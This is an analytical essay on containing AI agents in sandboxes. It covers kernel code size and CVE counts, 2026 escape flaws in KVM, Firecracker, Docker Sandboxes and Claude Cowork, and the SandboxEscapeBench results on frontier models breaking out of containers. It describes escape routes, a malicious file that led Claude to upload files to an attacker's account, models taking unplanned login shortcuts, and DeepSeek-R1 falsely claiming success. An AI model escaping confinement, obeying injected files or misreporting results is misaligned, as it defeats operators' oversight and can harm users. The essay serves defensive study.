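Biggs and colleagues present the Windows figure as the size of the kernel, but their source is a Quora page on how many lines of code Windows 10 contains. The Linux figure also overstates what a given host trusts. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page notes that any one system uses only a small subset of the source tree. An operator would want to know how many lines the host's kernel was built from, including any drivers it loads later, and how many of those lines an agent can cause to run. Counts for gVisor or Firecracker need similar care, because their code adds to the host kernel's.

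The argument about checking is stronger than the one about mistakes, because the effort needed for a proof grows faster than the length of the code. Heiser puts the original seL4 proof at 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of C and says that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If specification size is proportional to code length, proving 26 million lines in the same way would take about 100 million person-years. Dividing Linux into some 3,000 independent modules, each the size of seL4, would at best reduce this to about 34,000 person-years, but Linux does not divide so neatly. A small kernel can therefore be proved correct in a way that a large one cannot. This makes it safer only if somebody does the proof, and Heiser notes that three commercial microkernel systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have all had critical vulnerabilities.

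### Several components at once

Code size concerns a single component, whereas a sandbox guarantee usually needs several. Suppose it needs six, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being compromised in a given year. These figures are again only illustrative. The chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.114, or about 11 percent.

If the failures are related, the total can range from 2 percent, when one underlying fault causes all of them, to 12 percent, the simple sum.

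The formula also shows where smaller code would help most. Replacing one of the six components with a perfect one lowers the total risk from 11.4 to 9.6 percent. If one component, the host kernel, has a 20 percent risk and the other five stay at 2 percent, the total is 28 percent. Perfecting one of the five then lowers the total to 26 percent, while halving the kernel's risk lowers it to 19 percent. A vendor who shrinks an already small component is therefore improving the part that contributes least to the total risk.

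All this assumes that any single failure breaks the policy. When an attacker must defeat two layers in turn, adding code can reduce risk. Suppose a hostile program has a 10 percent chance of defeating the host kernel. If it must first defeat a user-space kernel, also with a 10 percent chance, and the two are independent, its chance of escaping falls to 1 percent, even though the operator is trusting more code. The improvement depends on the extra layer having few privileges. If the user-space kernel ran as root on the host, an attacker who took it over could bypass the second layer.

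### A study of critical Linux flaws

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure how much a smaller base would improve security. Linux is monolithic, meaning that its file systems, network code and device drivers all run in the processor's privileged mode, where a flaw in any of them can compromise the whole machine. A microkernel keeps only basic mechanisms in that mode and runs the other services as ordinary, separately confined programs called servers. The team assessed what effect each of the 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017 would have had in an operating system with all of Linux's functions built on the seL4 microkernel.

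They imagined a bug-free application that needs networking, stored files and a display. For each flaw, they assumed the worst outcome its description allowed and judged whether an attacker could still harm the application's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Two authors classified each flaw independently and the third settled disagreements. Three of the 115 flaws had too little information to classify, leaving 112.

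| Judgement | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless to the application under any microkernel design | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the microkernel is also formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to loss of a service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but data could still leak or change | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

A flaw in a driver for wireless peripherals is an example of the first category. In Linux the driver runs inside the kernel, so an attacker who exploits it may control the machine. In the imagined system the driver is a server that can communicate with the Wi-Fi server and the programs using it, and little else. The bug is still there, but the application no longer depends on the driver. An example from the last category is a touchscreen driver with access to an internal connection through which an attacker could replace the phone's startup code. Such an attacker gains control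 before any kernel starts, so even proving the kernel correct does not prevent the attack.

The headline result was that 96 percent of the flaws would no longer be critical, but other figures matter more to an operator who needs a policy to hold. If the policy forbids an agent to change files outside its project folder, a flaw that lets it corrupt the file server breaks the policy even if the flaw is no longer rated critical. For the imagined application, the design removed the problem entirely in 40 percent of cases. The figure rises to 57 percent if the operator can tolerate a service stopping, which Lampson and colleagues would call failing secure. These are still large reductions for a change of structure.

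But the judgements are hypothetical, and the people who made them favoured the design. Nobody had built the system they imagined, so they could assess only its effect on known Linux flaws, not any new flaws that the servers and the messages between them would introduce. Heiser is a leading advocate of seL4, and all three authors knew which answer would support their argument. They do not report how often the first two disagreed. Their margin of error, about nine percentage points, covers chance variation in the sample but not bias in the judging. A post on Heiser's blog, *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), called the monolithic design "fundamentally and irreparably broken from the security standpoint". The study does not justify so broad a claim, although sceptics can redo the classification using its published flaw-by-flaw table.

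The sample is also a poor match for the attacks an agent could make. A critical rating requires a score of at least 9 out of 10, and the scoring favours attacks that work over a network. An agent in a container doesn't need such an attack, because it already runs code on the machine. GhostLock, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in 2026, scored 7.8 because an attacker must already have local access, as ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* explains. Its discoverers at Nebula Security say that their exploit takes over the host from inside a container, yet the study would have excluded it. In addition, 74 of the 115 flaws in the sample have identifiers from 2016 or 2017, which may reflect where people were looking in those years more than how Linux had changed.

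### What a count of kernel vulnerabilities measures

The number of vulnerabilities in a large kernel doesn't show how many ways there are to escape from a container. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that the AI security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 unique Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026 and concluded that containers are no longer a safe boundary. Depthfirst has a commercial interest in alarming people about vulnerabilities, though its count may be accurate.

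Each published vulnerability has a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The kernel developers took over the numbering for Linux in February 2024. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, describes the procedure in *Linux CVE assignment process* (2026):

1. Developers mark a change as a bug fix, and it goes into a stable release.
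2. Three core reviewers go through these fixes, each with their own tools, and vote for those that close a potential vulnerability.
3. A fix with at least two votes gets a number, usually one or two weeks after its release.

The reviewers count any fix for a crash that a user can trigger, a memory error, or a leak of kernel secrets. They also count fixes for some conditions that only make the kernel print a warning. Many operators configure their machines to halt on any warning, so a user who can trigger one can shut those machines down. Kroah-Hartman says the total would drop greatly if that setting did not exist.

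The reviewers do not try to pick out the serious flaws. One of them, Jones (2024), argues in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* that this would be impossible, since a flaw that nobody can reach on one machine may be easy to exploit on another, and a minor flaw can be one step in a longer attack. In the first months, the team gave CVE numbers to 863 of 16,514 changes, about 5 percent, and withdrew 65 after objections. Kroah-Hartman tells users to ignore general severity scores for kernel flaws, because whoever assigns them does not know how a given system uses Linux. If he is right, Biggs and colleagues chose their sample by an unreliable measure.

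In February 2026 the team was issuing about 60 CVE numbers a week, and Kroah-Hartman estimated that only 10 of them applied to a typical system. If the same ratio held for Depthfirst's total, about 1,000 of the 5,976 would apply to a given host. Far fewer would let a confined program escape. Heiser counts about 10 critical Linux exploits a year in the same public catalogue.

Changes in the count are an even poorer measure of changes in the code. LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*, a news item about his blog posts, quotes him as saying that the project went from issuing no CVE numbers to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025, although nobody rewrote the kernel in that time. Even spread over a full year, 5,976 vulnerabilities would be 115 a week, nearly twice the February rate. A program of tens of millions of lines does not double in size in a few months, so most of the increase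 must come from people searching harder or recording more. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) relays a report linking the rise to language models analysing the code.

A review backlog can also produce a peak. In July 2026 the team published 432 CVE numbers within two days. Kroah-Hartman said the entries had waited weeks for review during six weeks of conferences and holidays, and that he cleared much of the backlog over a weekend, as the Russian news site linux.org.ru reported in *За 31 час разработчики Linux опубликовали 432 сообщения об уязвимостях ядра* (2026). SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) relayed speculation that AI-assisted bug hunting was the cause.

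The count can also be too low. The team normally numbers a flaw only after a fix exists, so the count leaves out flaws that nobody can patch yet. Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public* describes six flaws that were public before any had a number, one of them with a working exploit.

A kernel flaw that gives an attacker root access inside a container may not let the attacker escape to the host. In Red Hat's *fragnesia and friends when page cache vulnerabilities keep coming back*, an engineer describes using a 2026 flaw called Copy Fail in OpenShift, Red Hat's container platform. The engineer became root inside the container almost at once but could not reach the host. As with Anderson's tiger teams, one person's failure does not prove that escape is impossible, and Red Hat has an interest in the result because it sells OpenShift. The example does show that exploiting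 a kernel flaw and escaping a container are separate events, so the number of kernel flaws should not be used as a measure of escapes.

### Where size misleads

A line of code can help an agent escape only if the agent can cause it to run. Cybernews describes a flaw in kernel code written for IBM mainframes. Ordinary x86 machines could not run the code, and few people had examined it. After developers restructured it and added a virtual device, programs on any x86 machine with a recent kernel could reach the code by connecting to the machine itself. The security company XBOW found that a user with network administration rights, which many privileged containers have, could exploit the flaw to become root. Because the code was already in the source tree, counting lines would have shown little of the change in risk.

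Configuration can reduce the reachable code just as abruptly. After Copy Fail, Docker changed the default profiles of its container software to block the kernel interface involved. The kernel stayed the same size, but containers could no longer call that part of it. An early version of the block broke 32-bit programs, so Docker withdrew part of it and relied more on AppArmor and SELinux, two access-control systems that administrators can switch off. A host running neither has only a filter on the direct route to the interface, so two machines with identical code can be exposed to different degrees. Docker still calls patching the kernel "the real fix".

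Blocking works only for interfaces that programs can do without. GhostLock needs only the ordinary system calls that threads use to wait for one another, and blocking those would have stopped much legitimate software. A small amount of core code that every program can reach can therefore be more dangerous than a large driver that nobody loads.

GhostLock also shows why complexity matters separately from length. According to ITPro, a developer reused a helper function in a situation it was never written for, and the function cleared a pointer belonging to the wrong task. Each piece of code could look correct on its own. The likelihood of such mistakes depends on how many ways the parts of a program can interact, which a line count does not measure. The defect formula can account for complexity in its density term, but people usually use an average from unrelated software for that term. Even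 a short kernel can be complex. Heiser writes that seL4 has little internal modularity because its functions depend so heavily on one another.

The programming language also affects the density of flaws. Memory-safe languages like Rust are designed to prevent many of the errors on the kernel reviewers' list, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory after releasing it. A larger program in such a language could have fewer exploitable flaws than a smaller one in C. But the language would not have prevented the failure that Zarov and colleagues found, in which an inner sandbox could not start and the grading program continued without it. It also doesn't help where programmers switch the protections off, as they often must in kernel code that handles hardware directly.

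How the rate of change affects risk is less clear. Linux developers have made about nine changes an hour for the past decade, according to Kroah-Hartman, and the restructured mainframe code shows how a change can expose an old mistake. But GhostLock dates from 2011, and fifteen years of use did not reveal it. Leaving code unchanged also leaves it without fixes. ITPro reports that several long-term kernel versions still lacked the GhostLock fix in early July, although it was released in April. For an operator, the version running on the host can matter more than the quality of the latest one.

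Moving code out of the kernel does not always move it out of the TCB. LionsOS can reuse a Linux driver by running it in a virtual machine, which protects the rest of the system from the driver. Heiser acknowledges that a service that relies on the driver still has a large TCB. If an agent's network restrictions depended on such a driver, the operator would have to trust the driver and the Linux system around it, even if the kernel underneath were small. The TCB also includes parts that are not code, such as the processor and the person who approves requests.

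Size is most misleading in the choice between containers and microVMs. Depthfirst recommends moving untrusted workloads from containers to microVMs. This adds code, since the microVM software comes on top of the host kernel, but it leaves a smaller attack surface, which is the better reason for the move. That surface still includes KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, where researchers have also found flaws. Cybernews credits one of them, Hyunwoo Kim, with finding four, and Linux Magazine mentions PwnEscape, a KVM flaw that lets a guest break out to its host.

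## Flaws found in sandboxes that agents run in

In August 2026 Vercel, a cloud company, offered security researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking out of Vercel Sandbox, a service that runs code for AI agents. Vercel (2026) sets out the terms and describes what the service relies on. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM with its own kernel, on a physical machine that Vercel rents from Amazon. A container inside the microVM runs the customer's code. Vercel regards the container as a convenience for developers, so researchers earned nothing for escaping only from the container into the microVM. Vercel assumes that the code is hostile and already controls the microVM's kernel. Containment then depends on the microVM and on a firewall on the host that checks outgoing connections.

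Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai earned the maximum award of $50,000, as Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports. His flaw was in neither barrier.

### PwnEscape and the host's network code

The flaw, which Yibelo named PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), is in the part of the host's Linux kernel that processes network packets. Everything a virtual machine sends passes through this code. The virtual machine can leave some of the work on a packet to the host and supply instructions for it. The kernel checked a packet's header, followed instructions that could change the header, and then still relied on the earlier check. iTnews quotes Yibelo as saying that different parts of Linux "were allowed to trust different versions of the same packet."

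Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* reports that the researchers read host memory on the machines that run Vercel's live service, about 32 bytes with each packet. They ran code as root on the host only on their own laboratory equipment, where their tests also crashed a server and the virtual machines on it, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*.

In the laboratory demonstration, Yibelo ran Firecracker directly as root, without its jailer. The jailer, a standard precaution, is a companion program that removes most of Firecracker's privileges and confines what remains. With it in place, an attacker who took over Firecracker would have gained much less. But the flaw was in the host kernel, and Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports the researchers' claim that they could also make small changes to that kernel's memory.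 An attacker who can do that might not need Firecracker's privileges at all, so it is unclear how much the jailer would have helped.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) said that the flaw did not affect its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services. Vercel's hosts are also EC2 machines, but Vercel rents them as bare hardware, so Vercel is responsible for the host kernel.

The faulty code behind PwnEscape is in neither Firecracker nor KVM, although Vercel's chief executive called it a KVM flaw when he announced the finding, and early news reports did the same. A thorough review of Firecracker and KVM would therefore not have found it. Vercel's description of its design names the microVM and the firewall but not the host's network code, which carries every packet from the sandbox and was also part of the TCB.

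The Linux kernel team scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8 because they assumed an attacker first needs some privileges inside the guest. The disagreement hardly matters for an agent sandbox, because the agent already has those privileges under Vercel's threat model.

Kernel developers accepted a fix on October 8 and merged it into the main version of Linux six days later. Debian and Amazon Linux shipped corrected kernels, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing some of theirs at the end of the month. Users of rented virtual machines could not remove the flaw, because the fix has to be made on the host. One German hosting company, Netcup, began restarting its servers to install the fix, and another, Hetzner, added a temporary filter. Gerke traces the mistake to a Linux version from 2008. He adds that Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible for the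 fix, describes it as an extra safeguard, to be followed by a fuller check of incoming packet data.

### Flaws in the boundary itself

Januscape, another escape from 2026, was caused by a flaw in KVM itself. Hyunwoo Kim found the flaw in code that tracks a guest's memory. It had been there since 2010 and could give an attacker control of the host on both Intel and AMD processors. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, a security specialist explains that few people had examined the code because most machines let the processor do this work instead. Nested virtualization, which means running one virtual machine inside another, brings the code back into use. Google's bounty programme for KVM paid Kim $250,000, and Linux developers released a patch.

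Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) affects the same part of KVM and also requires nested virtualization. GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM flaw could let privileged L1 guest code escape* describes a public demonstration in which a guest created a file owned by root on the host. Operators whose agents do not need nested virtualization can turn it off, which avoids Zapscape and most of the exposure to Januscape.

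In April 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced a memory error in one of Firecracker's virtual devices. A guest with root privileges could use it to crash the Firecracker process and possibly run code on the host. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that running code would also require conditions such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. AWS itself found the flaw and fixed it in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1.

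A container's boundary is the host kernel, but not every host has every kernel flaw. AWS (2026) notes in a running bulletin on Copy Fail and related kernel flaws that one of them, Fragnesia, is in an optional module that Amazon Linux does not include.

A sandbox profile, the list of things a confined program may do, can also be flawed. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker Desktop for macOS Inference Server Permissive Allow List Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes an overly permissive profile for Docker's local model server. Code inside the sandbox could exploit this to run commands on the Mac with the user's permissions. Docker issued an update.

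### Shared files

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran on the user's computer and executed its commands in a Linux virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the virtual machine could access nothing on the host except the folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder.

In July 2026 Accomplish AI disclosed a flaw, which it named SharedRoot, in the macOS version. Its researchers told The Hacker News that a background program had shared the Mac's entire file system with the virtual machine and allowed writing to it. Only the root user inside the virtual machine could see this share, and Claude's commands ran as an ordinary user. Confining the agent to the chosen folder therefore depended on the guest kernel stopping an ordinary user from becoming root.

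The guest kernel had a publicly known flaw (CVE-2026-46331) that allowed this. After one short message from the researchers, the agent became root and could read and write files across the Mac with the logged-in user's rights, possibly including access keys and cloud credentials. No permission prompt appeared. The attack did not need a flaw in Apple's hypervisor, which was supposed to be the strong part of the design.

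Anthropic had planned for a compromise of the guest kernel. It lists six isolation mechanisms, two of which work outside that kernel and would still work if an agent became root. It also says that the hypervisor boundary limits the damage to the mounted workspace. If Accomplish AI described the share correctly, that was not true on macOS, because everything was already shared across the boundary.

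Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a label for reports that a company acknowledges but does not treat as flaws to fix. The Hacker News gives no reason for the decision. Anthropic did explain its position in an earlier dispute over the Windows version, after the security company Armadin found a way to run commands as root inside Cowork's virtual machine and remove its network restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports Anthropic's answer that the attacker would already need to be running code on the host. That objection is reasonable when the concern is an agent trying to get out, but it would not apply to SharedRoot, which began with a message to an agent inside the virtual machine.

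Anthropic later moved most of Cowork's work off users' computers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, though existing desktop installations can still run them locally. A cloud session has no direct access to the user's disk. When it needs a local file, it requests it through the Claude desktop app, which is supposed to open only folders the user has connected, so the app's folder check is now in the TCB.

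The local version had gained a similar dependency before SharedRoot became known. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork became unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent program onto the host and left only code execution inside. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code. But the agent's own file tools now run on the host too, and only a permission system in the application keeps them within the connected folders.

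Accomplish AI recommended sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the wider share read-only. It also suggested closing off the kernel features that had made the guest flaw reachable. Sharing only the connected folders matters most, because it takes the guest kernel out of the TCB for files elsewhere on the Mac.

Docker Sandboxes, which runs an agent's container inside a virtual machine, had several flaws in how the virtual machine and the host share folders and connections. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a collection of vulnerability records, lists one with a severity of 9.4 in the folder-sharing code on macOS. Another, with a severity of 8.7, was in a relay that lets programs inside the virtual machine talk to programs on the host. The relay checked that a connection point was inside the permitted folder, then looked it up again by name, and the guest could change what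 the name referred to between the two steps. *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, records a less severe flaw. When an operator attached a folder as read-only, only the container inside the virtual machine enforced the restriction, so code in the sandbox could still write to the folder by another route.

### Network rules and agent programs

An attacker who wants data may not need to escape the virtual machine. Cowork's network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to that API using the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API's address was on its list of permitted destinations. In its account of the episode, Anthropic concludes that listing an address permits everything that can be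 done there, including uploads to a stranger's account.

Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that session's credential. Anthropic says the proxy had to run there because the company's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The guest kernel is therefore part of the TCB for the new rule. An agent that became root in the guest, as in SharedRoot, might be able to tamper with the proxy.

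Docker's network rules had simpler gaps. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the list of permitted destinations did not cover name lookups, which can carry data out. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), a block on ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, lapsed when Docker's background program restarted. Both flaws affected versions before 0.33.0.

Other flaws take effect before any sandbox does. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three such flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run commands before the developer had said whether to trust the folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings file at startup and applied it. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read such settings only after the developer agrees to trust the folder.

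Vendors sometimes change their view of what a threat model covers. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, initially rejected the DuneSlide flaws in its sandbox as out of scope but later fixed them.

### Where the failures fell

The table compares the component that failed with the one that the design presents as the barrier.

| Flaw | What failed | What was supposed to be the barrier |
|---|---|---|
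| Januscape, Zapscape | KVM's memory management | The same |
| CVE-2026-5747 | A virtual device in Firecracker | The same |
| Fragnesia, in a container | The shared host kernel | The same |
| Docker's local model server | The sandbox profile | The same |
| PwnEscape | The host kernel's network code | The microVM and the host firewall |
| SharedRoot | The file share and the guest kernel | The hypervisor |
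| Docker Sandboxes, shared files | Folder sharing and the relay | The virtual machine |
| Docker Sandboxes, network rules | Rules with gaps in them | The same |
| Cowork uploads | A rule that permitted too much | The same |
| Claude Code at startup | The order in which the program read its settings | The developer's answer to the trust question |

The flaws in KVM and Firecracker depended on conditions that many operators can avoid, such as nested virtualization. Most of the others arose where someone had opened the sandbox so that the agent could do useful work. An agent needs files and usually a network connection, and each adds code or settings that the term "microVM" does not include. A virtual machine with no network and no shared folder would have been safe from PwnEscape and SharedRoot, but few people would find it useful.

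Anthropic draws a different lesson from its own failures: "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". It reports that gVisor, the hypervisors and the system-call filters across its products have been dependable, while its custom proxy failed. The Docker flaws seem to fit this pattern. But PwnEscape and Januscape, like GhostLock, remained through many years of wide use, so a component's age is poor evidence that it is trustworthy.

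Several of these mistakes also have the same form. The kernel in PwnEscape and the relay in Docker Sandboxes both checked something that the guest could change before they used it. Anthropic warns of a related problem with links inside shared folders, where a program must find out where a link leads before deciding whether to allow it. Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked is not enough in such cases, because the monitor was invoked and its decision was correct when it was made.

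### What a list of flaws leaves out

These findings do not give the rate at which sandboxes fail, because that would require knowing how many sandboxes people examined and how much effort they spent, including on attempts that found nothing, which mostly go unpublished. Contests make some failed attempts public. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) records that a contestant could not get an exploit of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, to work in the time allowed. Vercel also disclosed that its technology chief had an open-weight model without safeguards attack the sandbox. The model did not escape, though it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas, and wrote a program to search for faults automatically. Both results have the weakness that Anderson saw in failed break-ins.

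Money affects where researchers look for flaws. Google's $250,000 drew attention to KVM, and Vercel paid only for breaks in its own service that researchers could demonstrate live. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports that seven of the contest's 28 previously unknown flaws came from the AI category, a count that reflects which categories carried prizes as much as the quality of AI software. Some flaws never reach a public list. Yibelo says that many skilled researchers don't bother to report what they find, and one engineer claimed that PwnEscape could have sold for $1 million on the underground market.

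People who find a flaw have reasons to make it sound serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* repeats Accomplish AI's own estimate that SharedRoot exposed about 500,000 users. Vendors have reasons to make a flaw sound minor, and AWS itself is the source of the claim that PwnEscape did not affect its services. The most reliable details are those that both sides confirm, such as the memory leak on Vercel's machines.

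Attackers have not necessarily used the flaws that researchers demonstrate. News reports on PwnEscape found no confirmed exploitation. However, operators may have trouble noticing attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that security software on a user's computer cannot see inside Cowork's virtual machine, so a lack of reported attacks there is weak evidence that none took place.

The number of known flaws may also rise because searching has become cheaper. Yibelo's team found PwnEscape in three days with a system built around GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and put the cost of using the model at under $700. People chose the directions to pursue and checked the results, and the figure excludes their time. It also covers only one successful search, so it is weak evidence of the average cost. XBOW's system did more of the work itself on the mainframe code described earlier, including much of the exploit.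 Cybernews reports that human reviewers had thought the memory error the exploit relies on was too weak to matter.

AI tools can also shorten the time defenders have. Adel Ka, who works on security at Perplexity AI, said he rediscovered PwnEscape with an AI assistant in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of Vercel's bounty notice. A single word about the kind of interface involved was enough of a hint. Yibelo replied that the search had become much easier once developers were discussing the problem on public mailing lists. Even so, two hours is much shorter than the weeks some Linux distributions took to ship the fix.

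## Controlled tests of agents trying to escape

In a controlled test, the testers decide how many attempts to make and record every failure, whereas a public list of flaws leaves out most of the searches that found nothing. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks that measures how well AI agents can break out of containers. The team came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

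### How the benchmark works

Each run gives an agent a command shell in a container and hides a short text, the flag, in a file on the machine outside the container. The agent succeeds only if it submits the exact text. This check matters because some models falsely claim success. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87 percent of the failed runs that the team checked for false claims.

The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. In most tasks the agent has root privileges in the container, and it can reach the virtual machine and the internet over the network. The instructions tell the agent to escape and present the exercise as authorized security work, but they do not say what weakness to look for. The results therefore measure what a model can do when asked to escape, not how often it would try unprompted.

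The 18 tasks cover three layers. Four concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across machines. Eight concern the runtime, which starts each container and applies its settings, and six concern the host's kernel. The researchers planted a weakness in every task and wrote a working solution. Some weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as a container with full privileges. Others are published flaws, and those with CVE numbers date from 2016 to 2024. No task requires an agent to discover a new flaw.

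A security expert graded the tasks by difficulty from 1 to 5. A specialist should need less than ten minutes for a level 1 task and one to two hours for a level 5 task. Two more experts later graded the tasks independently, and the three grades for each task were always within two levels of each other. Each model attempted each task five times.

### First results and the update

In the first round, a model could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in every run at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, each had a success rate of 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.56). The paper reported no successes at levels 4 and 5. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of this round, adds that every successful breakout used an already disclosed weakness.

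Soon afterwards the team tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per run, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. The table, from the updated paper, shows the share of runs that succeeded. Its figures for the two older models differ slightly from those first reported because they exclude interrupted runs.

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All runs | Tasks solved at least once |
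|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 10 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 15 of 18 |
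| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 18 of 18 |

The newer models had 40 times the budget, so the table doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of longer attempts. Budget doesn't explain all the differences, because Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the same limit as Mythos Preview but succeeded in about two-thirds of their runs, compared with 84 percent for Mythos Preview. The levels describe human effort and are a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. Mythos Preview did much worse at level 4 than at level 5.

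With only five runs per task, the paper's confidence intervals are wide. A model that fails all five could have a true success rate as high as 43 percent on that task, and one that succeeds every time could have a rate as low as 57 percent.

A failed run did not always mean that the agent was incapable, either. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the sandbox stopped responding, and the team concluded that the agent had broken it while attempting an exploit. Marchand and colleagues count these runs as failures because a crash in real use would draw attention and stop the agent. This is reasonable for measuring escape, but a crash would still harm other users of a shared host. The team found 75 broken sandboxes among the newer models' failed runs, and in 18 of them the virtual machine itself had stopped responding.

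Some models stopped using their tools before the budget ran out. GPT-5.2 did this in 92 percent of its failed runs, while Opus 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27 percent of runs, well below the older GPT-5, and the paper suggests that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. A low score from a model that stops early is weak evidence that a container would hold it.

### Two totals for Opus 4.5

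The paper gives the overall result for Opus 4.5 as both 0.49 and 56 percent. The first figure is the share of runs that succeeded, 44 of 90. The paper describes the second as a share of "samples", its word for runs, but 56 percent matches no count of runs in the results. It matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, 10 of 18.

The paper compares this 56 percent with Mythos Preview's 100 percent, which also counts tasks solved at least once. Measured by runs, the success rate rose from 52 to 84 percent. The 52 percent comes from the updated table, where Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 of 84 completed runs. Two of those successes were on a level 5 task, so the earlier statement that no model had solved anything at that level no longer matches the paper's data.

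### Routes the evaluators did not intend

While developing the benchmark, the team discovered that models had reached the flag by four routes it had not planned:

- The virtual machine accepted remote logins from the container, and a model got in with a default password that anyone can look up.
- Another model used a default login key, also public. A configuration setting had prevented the virtual machine software from replacing this key with a new one.
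- In a kernel task, a model ignored the planted flaw and used an easier one in a different part of the same old kernel.
- In another kernel task, Opus 4.5 recognized the kernel's version and chose a different well-known flaw, although it had a ready-made exploit for the planted one.

The login routes bypassed the container's defences. For the test to be valid, the planted weakness had to be the only way to reach the flag, and that depended on the virtual machine's login settings as well as the container. The evaluators' trusted computing base was therefore larger than they had assumed. The agents remained inside the virtual machine, so these logins put nothing outside the test at risk. But the virtual machine, whose password was publicly known, was also supposed to contain any agent that escaped the container.

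The team turned off password logins, let the software replace the key, and removed the kernel feature and the container privilege that the remaining routes relied on. The team looks for such shortcuts by reading the records of successful runs, so it would miss a route that no model took. Zarov and colleagues likewise did not learn that their inner sandbox had never worked until an agent took advantage of the failure. In October 2026 AISI announced security changes to its evaluations of advanced models and said that work remained.

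### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

The formula for repeated attempts on a monitor that fails 1 percent of the time also applies to escapes. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, an invented figure, the chance of at least one escape in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.867, or about 87 percent.

After 35 attempts it is already a little over half. An operator who runs hundreds of agent sessions a day would reach that number within hours.

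The benchmark's success rates cannot go into this formula because they are averages across tasks of very different difficulty. At level 3, Opus 4.5's rate of 0.40 would imply a 92 percent chance of at least one success in five runs (1 − 0.6⁵), but Opus 4.5 solved only three of the seven tasks (43 percent) at least once in five runs. It succeeded in 14 of 15 runs on those three tasks and in none on the other four.

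The same thing happens whenever the chance of success, p, varies from one sandbox to another. For a sandbox picked at random, the chance of at least one escape in n attempts is

1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])ⁿ

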